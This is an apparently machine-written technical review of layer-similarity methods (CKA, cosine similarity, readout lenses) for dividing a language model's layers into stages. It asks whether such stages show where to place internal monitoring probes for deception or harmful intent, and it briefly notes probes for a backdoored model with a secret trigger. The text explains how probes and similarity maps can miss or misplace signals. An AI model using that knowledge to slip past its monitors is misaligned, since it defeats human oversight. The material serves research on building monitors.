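# Locating processing stages across a language model's layers, and whether they show where to place internal monitors

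## Layers, similarity scores and probes

A large language model turns text into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer adjusts the numbers produced by the previous one. These numbers, called activations, contain a lot of information that never appears in the output. Developers have therefore begun to run small classifiers, called probes, on the activations and use their scores to trigger alerts. A probe might flag a request for help with a cyberattack, or an answer that contradicts a document the model was given.

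Someone has to choose which layer a monitor of this kind reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, work that informed the probes now running in user-facing Gemini. The paper's probes read one fixed layer "from the middle of the model". This choice is a rule of thumb, though it may be a good one.

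Another line of research measures how similar the layers' activations are and uses the scores to divide a model's depth into a few stages. Each stage is a run of neighbouring layers that supposedly do one kind of processing. A developer could then use the stages to decide where to put a probe instead of guessing. For example, a deception probe could go just after the stage that processes a text's meaning. Whether this would work depends on how far a similarity score and a probe measure the same thing.

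### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. If hₗ is the stream as layer ℓ receives it and fₗ is what the layer computes, then

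hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

Expanding the equation gives the stream at any depth as the original token vector plus the sum of all updates so far. An early layer's update stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons remove earlier updates in this way.

Layer 21 receives everything that layer 20 received plus layer 20's update, which is only one term in a long sum, so the two layers' activations will look alike almost regardless of what layer 20 computes. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well a single linear map could turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, and found scores around 0.99 out of 1 in models of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They attributed this partly to each layer's update being small compared with the residual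 stream it is added to. When they subtracted the stream and compared the updates alone, the scores fell markedly.

### Centered kernel alignment

Most maps of stages use a score called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing layers. To compute it, researchers run the same set of inputs through a model and record the activations at two layers. This produces two tables, X and Y, one for each layer. Each table has one row per input and one column per feature, where a feature is one entry of the activation vector. Because each token in a text has its own vector, researchers usually average the vectors or keep only the last one.

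The first step is to centre them: subtract from every column its own average, so that only differences between inputs remain. The next is to compare them. Take each feature of X with each feature of Y, multiply their values input by input, and add up the products. Square each of these sums and add the squares together. The last step normalises the result, dividing it by the square roots of what X and Y would each score against themselves. In symbols,

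CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In a small example with three inputs and one feature per layer, the centred values are (-1, 0, 1) at one layer and (-1, 1, 0) at the other. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Doing the same for each list with itself gives 2. Linear CKA is therefore 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. The correlation between the two lists is 0.5, and with a single feature per layer, linear CKA always equals the squared correlation.

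With thousands of features, the score is easier to interpret as a comparison of how the two layers represent pairs of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that the score's numerator equals the overlap between two other tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, one for each layer, which record how similar every pair of inputs is. In the example, the first and third inputs are at opposite ends in one layer, while the first and second are at opposite ends in the other. The score is low because the inputs that are similar in one layer differ from those that are similar in the other.

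CKA doesn't change when all activations are scaled by the same factor, or when the whole cloud of points is rotated or reflected, which preserves the distances inside it. Replacing (-1, 0, 1) with (10, 0, -10) therefore leaves the score above at 0.25. Ignoring rotation makes sense in a transformer because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior, so the coordinates have no meaning by themselves. But a trained probe depends on the coordinates it was trained in. If layer 12 only rotated the stream, CKA across it would be 1, yet a probe trained on one side would be useless on the other until it was retrained.

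Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a common alternative to CKA. It finds a weighted mix of features in each of two layers such that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. The score stays the same under any invertible linear change to a layer, including stretching, so a direction along which the inputs barely differ counts as much as one that dominates the layer. CKA weights directions by how much variance they carry. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with CCA's invariance becomes meaningless once a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs, because all such layers get the same score. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features per layer, so this happens with any sample of 4,096 texts or fewer.

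They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points and used each score to match every layer with its counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA matched 99.3% of layers correctly, while CCA matched 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how they averaged it. This result did a lot to establish CKA, but it comes from convolutional networks. On small translation transformers, all the scores did reasonably well and one version of CCA did slightly better than most of the others, so CKA's advantage over CCA is less clear for transformer language models.

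Cosine similarity is simpler than either. It is the cosine of the angle between an input's vectors at two layers, averaged over inputs. Unlike CKA, it is sensitive to rotation, and it requires both layers to have the same width, as they do in a transformer. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared the two scores in an image transformer and found that they followed the same pattern across layers. They infer that successive layers rotate the residual stream very little, and attribute this to the additive update. If that carries over to large language models, the rotation described above, which would break a probe, is mostly a theoretical concern.

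### How much similarity comes free

The additive update lets one work out what CKA would be in a model with no stages at all. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, do this for an idealised stack in which every layer's update has the same covariance Σ and updates from different layers are completely uncorrelated. No layer repeats anything that another has written. After i layers the stream has covariance iΣ, after j layers it has covariance jΣ, and for i smaller than j the covariance between the two is iΣ, from the part they share. Put these into the formula and Σ cancels:

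CKA = i² / (i · j) = i / j

So in a 32-layer model, layers 31 and 32 score 0.97 even though their updates have nothing in common. Layers 1 and 2 score only 0.5, and so do layers 16 and 32. On a chart of all pairs, any two layers in the second half would therefore score at least as high as the first two layers do. Someone looking for blocks could easily see the second half as a long, settled late stage, even though the model does the same amount of new work at every layer.

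Real models have even higher CKA between neighbouring layers. Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of web text through sixteen language models and found averages from 0.86 to 0.99. The average for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.96, compared with about 0.90 from the i/j formula. The difference comes largely from updates that resemble one another. They also compared trained models with copies that had random weights, using a summary of CKA over all distances between layers. Both fell in the same low range, so the architecture determines most of the value, although training does shift it.

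A high score between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence of anything. A layer's update can matter a great deal and still be small beside the sum it joins, so a high score does not mean that the layers are idle, a reading Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject. Any boundary between stages would have to appear as a dip in these high and uneven scores.

### Probes and layer sweeps

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and likened them to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. A linear probe at layer ℓ computes

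score = σ(w · hₗ + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the activation vector, b is an offset, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels on a set of examples, without changing the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means learning 4,097 numbers.

The examples used to train a probe can be very simple. Anthropic trained probes to predict when a model with a secret trigger was about to misbehave, using contrast pairs, which are texts that differ only in the point of interest. Both texts asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, but one continued with a yes and the other with a no. Other teams label large datasets. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about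 building biological weapons.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two lies get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers get 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC averages over every alarm threshold, including many that nobody would use. A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day, and two probes with nearly equal AUROC may differ a lot at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use a variant that concentrates on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

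The most direct way to choose a layer for a probe is a layer sweep, which trains a probe at every layer and compares the results. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses a typical procedure. At each layer, the researchers train logistic regressions on labelled activations with five-fold cross-validation and average the AUROC. Scores can differ very little between layers. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a sweep for deception in Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The researchers chose layer 12, at a relative depth of 37.5%, where the score was exactly 1. The ten layers are practically tied on that test, so a map of processing stages could not identify a meaningfully better one among them. Harder data would be needed to show any real difference.

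Such probes also differ more in what they detect than their names suggest. A deception probe concerns the model's own statements. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, narrow the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Because belief is hard to establish, most of their training examples contradict something earlier in the same text, such as the model saying that a test passed after a tool reported that it failed. Their definition does not require deceptive intent, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. By contrast, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that probes trained on pairs of instructions detected the intent to deceive more than any particular content in their tests. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well their probes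 performed. Two "deception" probes may therefore detect different things, and there is no obvious reason why both should work best at the same depth.

Probes for harmful intent mostly estimate whether the user's request is malicious, using the prompt before the model has answered. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because the task is hard, since a malicious request looks very much like a defender's legitimate one. *False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that classifiers of this type may learn surface patterns in the wording of their training prompts instead of harmfulness itself. If that is right, a sweep across layers using those prompts would find the layer where the wording patterns are easiest to detect.

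A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations it reads. A linear probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra computation at about 0.1%, though this figure is illustrative because the real one would disclose details of their model. By comparison, having Claude 3.5 Haiku screen the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25%. Because probes need so little computation, a monitor can read several layers at once, which makes the choice of layer matter somewhat less. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

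### Three claims in the word "stage"

Researchers who say that a model's layers fall into stages may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

A boundary between stages may mean that the activations change, so that inputs close together on one side of it are further apart on the other. CKA can measure this kind of change, but the change marks a boundary only if it is concentrated at isolated transitions. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026), which studies simple residual networks, measures the change as 1 minus the CKA of consecutive layers and distinguishes smooth profiles from those with isolated transitions.

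People who report a boundary between stages may mean that the layers beyond it do a different job. Similarity scores can't settle this, because they are computed only from the model's normal runs. Testing it requires skipping, reordering or otherwise disturbing the layers and checking how the output changes. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes such experiments, which suggested three classes of layer, with the middle class the largest.

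A stage may also be defined by where a property becomes readable, meaning that a probe for it fails at shallow layers and succeeds at deeper ones. This is the sense that matters for placing a monitor, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows only a correlation between activations and a property, not whether the model uses the property. In one study the review describes, probes recovered a property even from models whose training data did not require them to track it.

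A probe's accuracy can change sharply between two layers that CKA scores as nearly identical. Suppose inputs differ along only one direction at some layer, with variance 1. The next layer keeps that direction and adds an unrelated one that marks each statement as honest or deceptive, at a tenth of the size and so with variance 0.01. A deception probe would go from chance accuracy at the first layer to perfect accuracy at the second. CKA between the two layers would be 1 / √(1 + 0.0001), or 0.99995, so a similarity map would show no boundary there. A large update unrelated to deception would lower CKA, but could leave an existing deception signal as readable as before.

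Alain and Bengio used probes to study ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, asking whether its successive layers merely refine what they receive or change it more fundamentally. They pointed to three boundaries, known in advance, where the architecture itself changes the format of the activations by shrinking the image and adding channels. Probe error barely changed across the first two, going from 0.88 to 0.87 and from 0.76 to 0.77, but fell clearly across the third, from 0.51 to 0.41. It also fell by 0.08 between some layers well inside a block.

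## Maps of layer similarity and the stages read from them

Researchers must use measurements to divide a transformer's layers into stages, because its architecture, unlike ResNet-50's, has no built-in stage boundaries.

Most studies of layer similarity start from a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every layer and a score for each pair. On a heatmap, a stage should appear as a bright square along the diagonal, because its layers score high with one another and low with layers elsewhere. Some researchers pick out and name the squares by eye. Others compute the boundaries with a rule, which can partly determine how many stages they find.

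### Blocks found by eye

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, studied RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, three encoders, which read a whole text at once and don't continue it. They fine-tuned each model separately on twelve language tasks. The classifier in these models uses the representation of a special token at the front of the text, and the researchers computed CKA on that token alone.

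Before fine-tuning, the similarity between ALBERT's layers decreased gradually with distance. After fine-tuning on one of the tasks, the 24 layers split into two clusters, roughly the first 10 and the last 14. Nearly every RoBERTa and ALBERT model showed two such clusters. ELECTRA showed a faint version of this pattern on only a few tasks.

Phang and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, then tested a prediction that follows from them. If the later layers all hold nearly the same vector, a model should still work when some of them are removed and an intermediate vector goes straight to the classifier. RoBERTa lost very little. Without its top four layers, the model trained on Yelp reviews scored 95.5 instead of 96.1. ELECTRA did very badly after almost any such cut. The heatmaps had therefore predicted a real difference between the models. However, the clusters appeared only after training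 on one narrow task, and only in the one token that the classifier reads, so they are weak evidence about a general-purpose chat model.

Similarity maps of models that write text from left to right have shown three blocks of very unequal size. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) computed CKA for Pythia, a family of open models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the first three layers formed one group, the final layer formed another, and the layers between them formed the third. The early group also had three layers in two smaller versions, but only two in the 2.8-billion version. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found the same division in the 12-billion version (layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36), using cosine similarity on the last token of about 26,000 exam questions.

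Two measures and two sets of inputs agree, which is mildly encouraging. The additive update doesn't easily explain the result either. In the idealised stack with no stages, where CKA is i/j, layers 1 and 3 would score only 0.33, and the last layer would look almost exactly like the one before it. But this division is nearly useless for placing a probe, because the middle block covers 32 of 36 layers, and most people choosing a layer by rule of thumb would pick one from that block anyway.

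In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) also report three stages, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. They ran 2,000 Wikipedia passages through GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Their CKA compares two inputs differently, using a bell-shaped function of the distance between them that is near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for all pairs beyond a certain distance. They also took activations before the residual addition, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from maps of the residual stream.

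The paper describes CKA as "enabling automatic identification" of the three phases, but it gives no algorithm for this, only a heatmap and a description of its blocks. The names of the phases rely on a separate measurement. For each layer, Fu and colleagues fitted the linear map that best turns the layer's input into its output, and counted how many directions the map substantially uses. In GPT-2 the first three layers score 683, 740 and 728, and the fourth drops to 323. The count then rises at every layer (357, 384, 419, 468, 540, 628, 711) until it reaches 756 at the last. The break after the third layer is obvious, but the count rises steadily from compression to specialization, so the boundary between those two phases has to be chosen. RoBERTa has no compression phase on this measure.

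Fu and colleagues ran a bootstrap, resampling their 2,000 passages 20 times. The middle-layer dip appeared in every resample, which supports the finding. The bootstrap covered eight measures of the fitted maps, but not the CKA matrix or the position of any boundary.

### A score for each boundary

Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, compute boundaries directly from the CKA matrix for use in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them. The small model reads the large model's activations at a few layers, and choosing those layers is similar to choosing where to place a monitor.

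If Mₗ is the row of the matrix for layer ℓ, holding its CKA with every layer, the score for the step from layer ℓ to the next is

δₗ = ‖Mₗ₊₁ − Mₗ‖

Two neighbouring layers in the same stage should have nearly the same relations to all the other layers, so their rows should nearly match and δ should be small. A large peak in δ marks a boundary. Comparing whole rows uses more of the matrix than comparing only neighbouring layers, and it can detect a shift in a layer's relations to distant layers even when that layer resembles the one before it.

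The formula gives different results for different models. On 200 chat conversations, Qwen3-4B had several boundaries, with two large compartments in the middle. Llama-3.1-8B had similar CKA throughout, except in its first and last layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that CKA patterns differed between models, though they barely changed between datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that boundaries found in one model hold in another.

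Part of the result for Llama would appear even without stages. In the no-stage stack with 32 layers, δ falls smoothly from 0.93 between layers 1 and 2 to 0.22 between layers 16 and 17 and 0.11 between layers 31 and 32. The first layer would therefore stand out there too, but the last would not, so the last layer's separation in Llama is more informative than the first's. Goel and colleagues state no threshold for how large a peak must be, so the number of compartments is a matter of judgement.

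They also tried using the scores to choose layers. One version of their method picks the set of layers whose combined activations are most varied, and another adds only layers with high CKA transition scores to the set. They report that the first version, which doesn't use CKA, did best on average, with 1.6% to 2.2% more accepted draft tokens than the standard choice of three layers. Using CKA boundary scores to choose layers therefore didn't improve the results, but this is only weak evidence about monitors, because a draft model needs different information from a deception probe.

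### A rule that always finds two boundaries

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) gives the most fully specified procedure. The paper studies eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compares the directions in the residual stream that carry information about the next token, rather than the activations themselves.

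A model turns its final residual stream into a prediction with a fixed readout. The same readout mostly fails at earlier layers, where the information has a different form. A lens is a correction, learned separately for each layer, that makes the readout work there:

h′ₗ = (I + Aₗ) hₗ + bₗ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the stream as it is. Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ until the readout of h′ₗ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Lombardo and colleagues trained their lenses on 226 million tokens of mixed text. They then reduced each Aₗ to the k directions on which it acts most strongly, which together span a subspace of the residual stream. Their score for two neighbouring layers, readout subspace similarity, is the average cosine of the k angles between the two subspaces:

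RSSₗ = (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

Two walls meeting at a right angle would score 0.5, the average of a cosine of 1 for the line they share and 0 for their remaining, perpendicular directions. The researchers varied k from 1% to 50% of the stream's dimensions. Large values of k reduce the contrast between pairs of layers, since even two random subspaces that each take half the dimensions score about 0.64.

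Plotted against depth, the score rises, stays roughly level and then falls. The following steps turn this profile into phases:

1. Smooth the profile with a bell-shaped average that has a standard deviation of two layers.
2. Cut it in half at the middle layer.
3. In the first half, draw a straight line from the first point to the last. The layer where the profile lies furthest from this line is the first boundary.
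4. Do the same in the second half to get the second boundary.
5. Repeat with k at 5%, 10% and 15%, and keep the most common answer, or the median if all three differ.

On average, the three phases took up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the phases as gathering candidates for the next token, narrowing them down, and writing the chosen token in the form the readout needs.

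They base their claim of robustness on curve fits and on varying k. Single-humped curves fit most of the profiles with an R² of at least 0.9 (the lowest was 0.75), and more flexible curves fit no better. When they tried values of k outside the 5% to 15% range, the boundaries had a spread of at most 3.9%.

Neither result shows that boundaries exist. The rule splits the profile in the middle and picks the point furthest from the line in each half, so it returns two boundaries for any profile. This guarantees one boundary in each half, which the paper's appendix treats as confirmation that the boundaries are reliably located there. A smooth hump should also fit well if similarity rose and fell with no corner anywhere. Every value of k uses the same trained lenses, so agreement across k doesn't show that the result would hold for other data or training runs.

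The rule can produce three phases from a similarity curve that has no stages. If similarity at relative depth x were 4x(1 − x), a parabola, the line from the start to the middle would be 2x. The gap between the curve and the line, 2x − 4x², is largest at x = 1/4, so the first boundary would fall there and, by symmetry, the second at 3/4. The rule would give phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. The published averages have spreads of ±6.9, ±12.4 and ±8.6 percentage points, and the parabola's phases fall within all three ranges.

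Comparing models of different depth gives better evidence. If the profile were a parabola stretched to fit each model, every added layer would lengthen the last phase by a quarter of a layer. In Qwen2.5 the last phase didn't lengthen at all, and in OLMo2 it grew by only 0.11 layers per added layer. Stretching a parabola can't produce a final phase of nearly fixed length. The evidence from the first phase is less convincing, because it grew by 0.11 layers per added layer in Qwen2.5 but by 0.26 in OLMo2, almost exactly what the parabola would give. Each of these slopes comes from a handful of models. If the first and last phases have roughly fixed lengths, the 20/59/21 split is a poor guide for a model much deeper or shallower than these eight.

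Other measurements partly support a distinct last phase. The layers' updates grow up to tenfold in that phase. Without a lens, the readout picks the model's eventual token 3% to 10% of the time in the middle phase and 30% to 50% in the last, but with a lens, accuracy climbs smoothly through all three phases. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their measure tracks only information about the next token, and nothing links its boundaries to the depth at which deception becomes readable.

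### Sharp drops and gradual change

Some boundaries are so sharp that any sensible rule would find them. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (Miele, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes one between layers 5 and 6 of a small, 12-layer masked diffusion language model. Such a model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several passes. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5 and 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. It averaged 0.808 within layers 1 to 5 and 0.998 within layers 6 to 12, but only 0.060 across the two groups.

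The additive update can't account for this, because in the no-stage stack layers 5 and 6 would score 0.83 and the average across the two groups would be 0.35. If layer 6's update is uncorrelated with the stream and has the same shape and c times the variance, CKA across it is 1/(1 + c). A score of 0.162 then requires c to be about 5, so layer 6 would have to write about five times as much variance as everything before it. CKA alone can't distinguish a thorough reorganisation of the activations from a few very large entries that dominate the score.

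Miele and colleagues found the same boundary at five noise levels, which differ in how many tokens are hidden. This shows that the boundary is stable across inputs to one trained model, but not that it is stable across training runs. They used the map to build a smaller model in which one repeated block, initialised from layer 6, replaces the middle of the stack. After a short adaptation, this model produced better text than one that started without the pretrained weights, but that comparison doesn't test whether layer 6 was a better choice than its neighbours.

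In *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) describe gradual change across the layers of three physics transformers, with no sharp reorganisation at any single layer. These networks sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider, by whether they came from a top quark. The researchers trained each network from three random seeds and computed linear CKA on 5,000 jets, which gave nine heatmaps. In all three networks, neighbouring layers were highly similar, and even the first and last layers kept substantial similarity. The researchers compared only the channels whose values don't depend on the observer's frame of reference, so they could have missed a sharp change in the rest of the activations.

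The jet networks also have 12 layers, and both teams used linear CKA, so neither depth nor the measure explains the difference. Being a masked diffusion model doesn't explain it either. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a much larger masked diffusion model with 32 layers. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.930, and CKA also showed a smooth change. The only exception they note is the step from the token embeddings to the first layer.

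The layers of LLaDA-8B were not interchangeable, even though they changed smoothly from one to the next. Zhong and colleagues removed four layers at a time and measured accuracy on school maths problems. Accuracy was 70% for the intact model, 0% without the first four layers, 30% without layers 15 to 18, and 10% without the last four. These figures are rough because the test used only ten problems, but the early and late layers do appear to matter more than a smooth similarity map would suggest.

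### A boundary set by intervention

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, locate a boundary by altering activations rather than by measuring layer similarity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 144 calendar questions, such as which month comes three months after May. At each layer, they computed the average activation for each month, then added the difference between two months' averages to the activations as the model ran. Adding it at the starting month's token works like changing the question, while adding it at the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, works like changing the answer.

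Changing the question shifted the model's preference in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer did so in the last third. Haim and McNamee conclude that the models have two phases, one that processes context and one that forms the prediction. They mark the switch with one line per model but give no formula for placing the line.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. At some depth, attention has already copied what the answer requires from the month's token to the last token, so editing the month's token after that can no longer change the answer. The switch would then mark when information moves between tokens in this particular task, and might occur at a different depth in another task. But the researchers also found that, on ordinary Wikipedia text, the angle between two tokens' vectors began to track how different the model's predictions for them were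 at about the same depth.

A switch at two thirds of the depth is somewhat earlier than the 79% at which Lombardo and colleagues' last phase begins on average. The comparison with Goel and colleagues is more informative because they also studied Llama-3.1-8B, in its instruction-tuned version. The switch would fall near layer 21, where their CKA map is nearly uniform. Layers can apparently start doing a different job without much change in how the activations arrange the inputs. A developer who relied on the CKA map would then miss the switch.

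### The boundary rules compared

The table below shows how each study identified its stages, and whether its method could have found no boundary. Researchers who judged a heatmap by eye could report no boundary, and several did, but they had no fixed standard for deciding. None of the studies estimates how often its method would find similar boundaries in a model without stages.

| Study | Models | Stages reported | Boundary rule | Could it return "no boundary"? |
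|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA | Two; mostly none in ELECTRA | By eye | Yes, and it did |
| *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* | Pythia | Three | By eye | Yes |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia-12B | Three | By eye | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Three | By eye; no algorithm given | Yes |
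| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Several in Qwen; only the first and last layers distinct in Llama | Peaks in the difference between neighbouring rows; no threshold given | Yes, depending on the threshold |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | Three | Point furthest from a straight line, once in each half | No, always two boundaries |
| Miele and colleagues | 12-layer masked diffusion model | Two | Sharpest drop between neighbours, judged by eye | Yes |
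| Zhong and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | No division after the first layer | By eye | Yes, and it did |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Three jet-tagging transformers | None | By eye | Yes, and it did |
| Haim and McNamee | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | Two | Depth at which edits to the answer take over from edits to the question | Yes, if both had worked at the same depths |

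## Ways a similarity score can mislead

Most of the boundary rules in that table use the similarity scores without correcting for errors in them. CKA has several known faults, each of which can create a boundary where little has changed, hide a real one, or move one to another layer. Researchers documented most of these faults between 2021 and 2024, largely in image networks and small language models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also found some of them in large language models, one in a far more extreme form.

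### A few inputs can decide the score

CKA multiplies activations together and squares the sums, so an input with very large activations counts for far more than the others. For example, suppose four inputs have a single feature, with values (1, 1, -1, -1) at one layer and (1, -1, 1, -1) at the next. The products cancel, so CKA is 0. If a fifth input has the value 10 at both layers, centring turns the two lists into (-1, -1, -3, -3, 8) and (-1, -3, -1, -3, 8). The products of matching entries now sum to 80 and the squares in each list sum to 84, so CKA rises to 80² / 84², or 0.91, even though the first four inputs are no more alike across the two layers than before.

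An outlier at only one of the layers has the opposite effect. If four inputs have the values (1, 1, -1, -1) at both layers, CKA is 1. If a fifth input has the value 0 at the first layer and 10 at the second, CKA drops to 0.05, although the other four values are unchanged. An input whose value suddenly becomes very large therefore creates a boundary. It hides any boundary between the layers where its value stays large, and creates another when its value shrinks.

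Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found outliers of this kind behind the blocks in image networks. Heatmaps of very deep or wide ResNets often show a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. To explain these runs, they used a version of the formula based on principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most:

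CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i of X, and uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. The corresponding quantities for Y are μⱼ and vⱼ. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance at both layers, the other terms are negligible and CKA is approximately ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², which measures how closely the two lists of first-component positions agree.

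In the networks with blocks, a small group of images had positions on the first component orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an identical network trained from a different random start. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. They also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance, which removed the blocks without lowering accuracy.

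A single input can push a CKA score almost to 0, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They start with two identical copies of a layer's activations and, in one copy, move the activations for one input steadily further away. For a typical input, their theorem implies that CKA falls towards about √D / n, where n is the number of inputs and D is the effective dimension, roughly how many directions share the variance. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, that is 0.01. In the image network they tested, the activations had to move a very long way before the score collapsed.

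They also retrained an image classifier to make its CKA map resemble a chosen picture, such as a Christmas tree or a goblin, while keeping its outputs. Accuracy was originally 85.9% and stayed between 85.3% and 85.7% after retraining. Evidently, a map can gain or lose boundaries with hardly any change in what the network does. But nothing in ordinary training pushes a network toward such maps, so the experiment is mainly a warning about models whose training is unknown.

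### Massive activations

Large language models contain outliers big enough to have this effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations, which are extreme values that a handful of tokens have in a few channels (single entries of the activation vector). They usually occur at the marker that starts the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked this first token in six models as they processed 7,500 school maths problems. Its vector typically grew 1,000 to 10,000 times longer at one of the first few layers. Within each model, this happened at the same layer whatever the text, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

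If the first token's vector is much longer than the others, it provably dominates the activations. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. The strongest single direction in the activations then accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. For example, if the first of 1,001 tokens has a vector of length 100 and the rest have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 1,000, so the minimum share is about 91%. If the first vector has length 1,000, the minimum is about 99.9%.

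If each row of the activation table is a token, the map will show one boundary where the massive activation appears and another where it fades, and the layers between them will look almost identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once the massive activation has emerged, the token's vector keeps its length and direction through the middle layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that after a certain layer, the first token's vector has a cosine similarity near 1 between any two layers, while the similarity of every other token's vector falls as the layers get further apart. The same model could therefore appear to have one long middle stage or to change steadily, depending on whether the map includes the first token.

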